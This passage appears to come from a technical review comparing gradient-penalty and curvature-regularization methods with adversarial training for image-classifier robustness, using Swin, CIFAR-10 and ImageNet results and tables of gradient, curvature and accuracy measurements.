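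Results from the Swin networks are consistent with this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues plotted gradient norms for the clean images that each network misclassified. The norms clustered at large values in the adversarially trained network, while the penalized network had many more small ones. The penalty seems to act partly on these misclassified images, where it can't help.

A heavier penalty reduces clean accuracy because a network's scores must change quickly in some directions to separate similar classes. The penalty discourages all such changes, including those that no attacker within the budget could exploit. Once its weight is high enough, the network can reach a lower training objective by giving up a fine distinction than by keeping it. Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that accuracy fell rapidly when they regularized beyond a certain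 point, even though people still couldn't distinguish many of the adversarial images from the originals.

In Finlay and Oberman's bound, large perturbations count less against the attacker when t is larger. The required penalty weight grows without limit as t approaches 1/C, where C is the greatest curvature. In the logistic example, C is 0.25 · 10² = 25, so the argument gives no finite weight for t ≥ 0.04.

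A stronger penalty can still be worth the loss of clean accuracy if the original penalty was weak. When Finlay and Oberman increased λ tenfold on CIFAR-10, adversarial error fell by 6.5 points at 2/255 and 11.7 points at 8/255, while clean error rose by only 2.6 points. On ImageNet, the same increase also raised clean top-five error by 2.6 points. Adversarial error fell by 17.8 points at 2/255 but by only 1.6 points at 8/255, where accuracy rose from 2.5% to 4.1%.

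Increasing the penalty helped the Swin network less, because its original penalty was already heavier than the first-order derivation gives. The best of the heavier penalties raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by more than that.

### Linearity and curvature of the Swin networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how smooth the loss was in the two robust Swin networks. The gradient, Hessian and curvature values are averages over 3,200 clean validation images. The local linearity error is the squared gap that ELLE penalizes, measured within 4/255 of each of 10,000 images.

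| Measure | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (ℓ2) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hessian norm | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Normalized curvature | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Local linearity error, mean | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Local linearity error, geometric mean | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At the clean images, the two networks have almost the same normalized curvature. The adversarially trained network's average is higher by 0.02, which is less than the standard error of either average (about 0.03). In a separate sample of 1,000 images, the penalized network's average was slightly higher.

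Across the budget, the mean linearity error is 2.3 times as high under the gradient penalty, a difference too large to be due to the choice of images. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, is only 1.7 times as high, so part of the difference in the means comes from a minority of images with unusually large errors.

These errors are small in absolute terms. The root-mean-square gap is 0.0043 for the penalized network and 0.0029 for the adversarially trained one, far too little to change many predictions. But random points seldom lie in the directions an attacker would choose, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also took measurements along the straight line from each clean image to the result of a five-step PGD attack at 4/255.

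Very close to the clean image, the adversarially trained network had the higher average loss. Further out, the penalized network did. The two networks started with similar gradient norms, which grew along the path in both but faster in the penalized one. Its curvature also rose sharply a short distance from the image. The accuracies under AutoAttack follow the same course. These are the points of accuracy lost for each additional brightness level:

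| Range | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/255 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

Curvature at the clean image therefore can't explain the gap between these two networks. The penalty makes the loss as smooth there as adversarial training does, but the smoothness fades faster with distance from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may overfit to clean images, which would explain its good measurements there despite its lower robustness. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average gradient norm almost determined vulnerability at about 1.3/255. The two Swin networks have the same average gradient norm, but their robust accuracy at 4/255 differs by 4.5 points.

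The evidence along the attack path is only suggestive, because it covers one pair of networks and a weak attack, and the curvature values come from just two iterations of the power method.

### Whether the baselines create the trend

The gaps for the Swin network at 1/255 and 2/255 may be too small, because its baseline was trained on attacks of 4/255. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, adversarial training at the matching budget lowered the error at 2/255 by 6 points. If training at 1/255 improved the Swin baseline by only 4 points at that budget, the gap would be as large as the one at 4/255, and the trend would disappear.

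However, the weight of the Swin network's gradient penalty was also set for 4/255. A weight chosen for 1/255 might improve the Swin network's accuracy at that budget too, and the experiment doesn't show which network would gain more. A lighter penalty is not always better at a small budget. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 tests, the lighter penalty was 6.5 points worse at 2/255.

Comparisons with a separate adversarially trained network for each budget are better evidence, and the gap still grows in them. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, it grows by 11 points between 2/255 and 8/255. In the tests of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which extend to 16/255, LLR and CURE each fall about 3 points further behind when the budget doubles.

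Different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy can't explain the whole trend either. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 is more accurate on clean images than the more strongly penalized network, and its lead under attack still grows from 1.7 points at 2/255 to 4.8 at 8/255.

Another fair comparison is with a baseline that takes a similar amount of compute to train. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network for 100 epochs with FGSM from a random start. At epoch 43, just before it collapsed, its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 0.8 points lower than that of the network trained with the gradient penalty. After the collapse, at epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. More stable single-step methods such as N-FGSM might have done better.

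### Gaps when both accuracies are low

The difference in points can't keep growing indefinitely, because both accuracies eventually approach zero. On ImageNet at 16/255, LLR trails adversarial training by only 0.2 points, but the accuracies are 6.1% and 6.3%. Expressing the substitute's robust accuracy as a share of the adversarially trained network's gives a better comparison at large budgets:

| Substitute and data | Budgets | Share at smaller budget | Share at larger budget |
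|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 | 98% | 77% |
| Gradient penalty, ImageNet | 1/255, 4/255 | 99% | 92% |
| CURE, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 16/255 | 93% | 74% |
| LLR with one search step, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 16/255 | 90% | 68% |
| LLR, ImageNet | 4/255, 16/255 | 118% | 97% |

The share falls in every row. For LLR and CURE on CIFAR-10, the 3 extra points between 8/255 and 16/255 understate the decline, since the adversarially trained network has lost nearly half of its robust accuracy by 16/255. The last row is less reliable than the others because the accuracies at 16/255 are so low, and it doesn't include LLR's much lower clean accuracy at that budget.

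### How far from the image training reaches

LLR beats adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is the clearest exception to the claim that the substitutes match adversarial training only at small budgets. LLR is also the substitute most like adversarial training. Its search covers the whole budget, so its penalty acts directly on the error that grows with the budget. LLR falls behind when its search takes only one step.

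Results from other methods suggest that the gap depends on how far from the clean image training reaches. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference step changes each colour value by about 0.05 of a brightness level, and their method trails adversarial training by 12.7 points at 8/255. CURE's step probably covers 6.9 levels, and its gap is 4.4 points on a WideResNet. LLR covers all 8 levels and outperforms adversarial training. However, the networks and attacks differ, and one result does not fit the pattern. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acts only at the clean image, yet it trails by just 2.5 points at 8/255, probably in part because their baseline is weak.

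The Parseval results need a different explanation because Parseval training doesn't penalize the input gradient or use a linear approximation. Its constraint on the weights doesn't depend on the size of the attack. For a given Lipschitz constant, the size of perturbation an image can safely withstand depends on its margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. Some images have margins large enough for small perturbations but not for larger ones, and the constraint doesn't encourage larger margins. Adversarial training does, because an image has a high loss if the attack can change its classification. Later certified networks also encourage larger margins, through the offset in their training loss.
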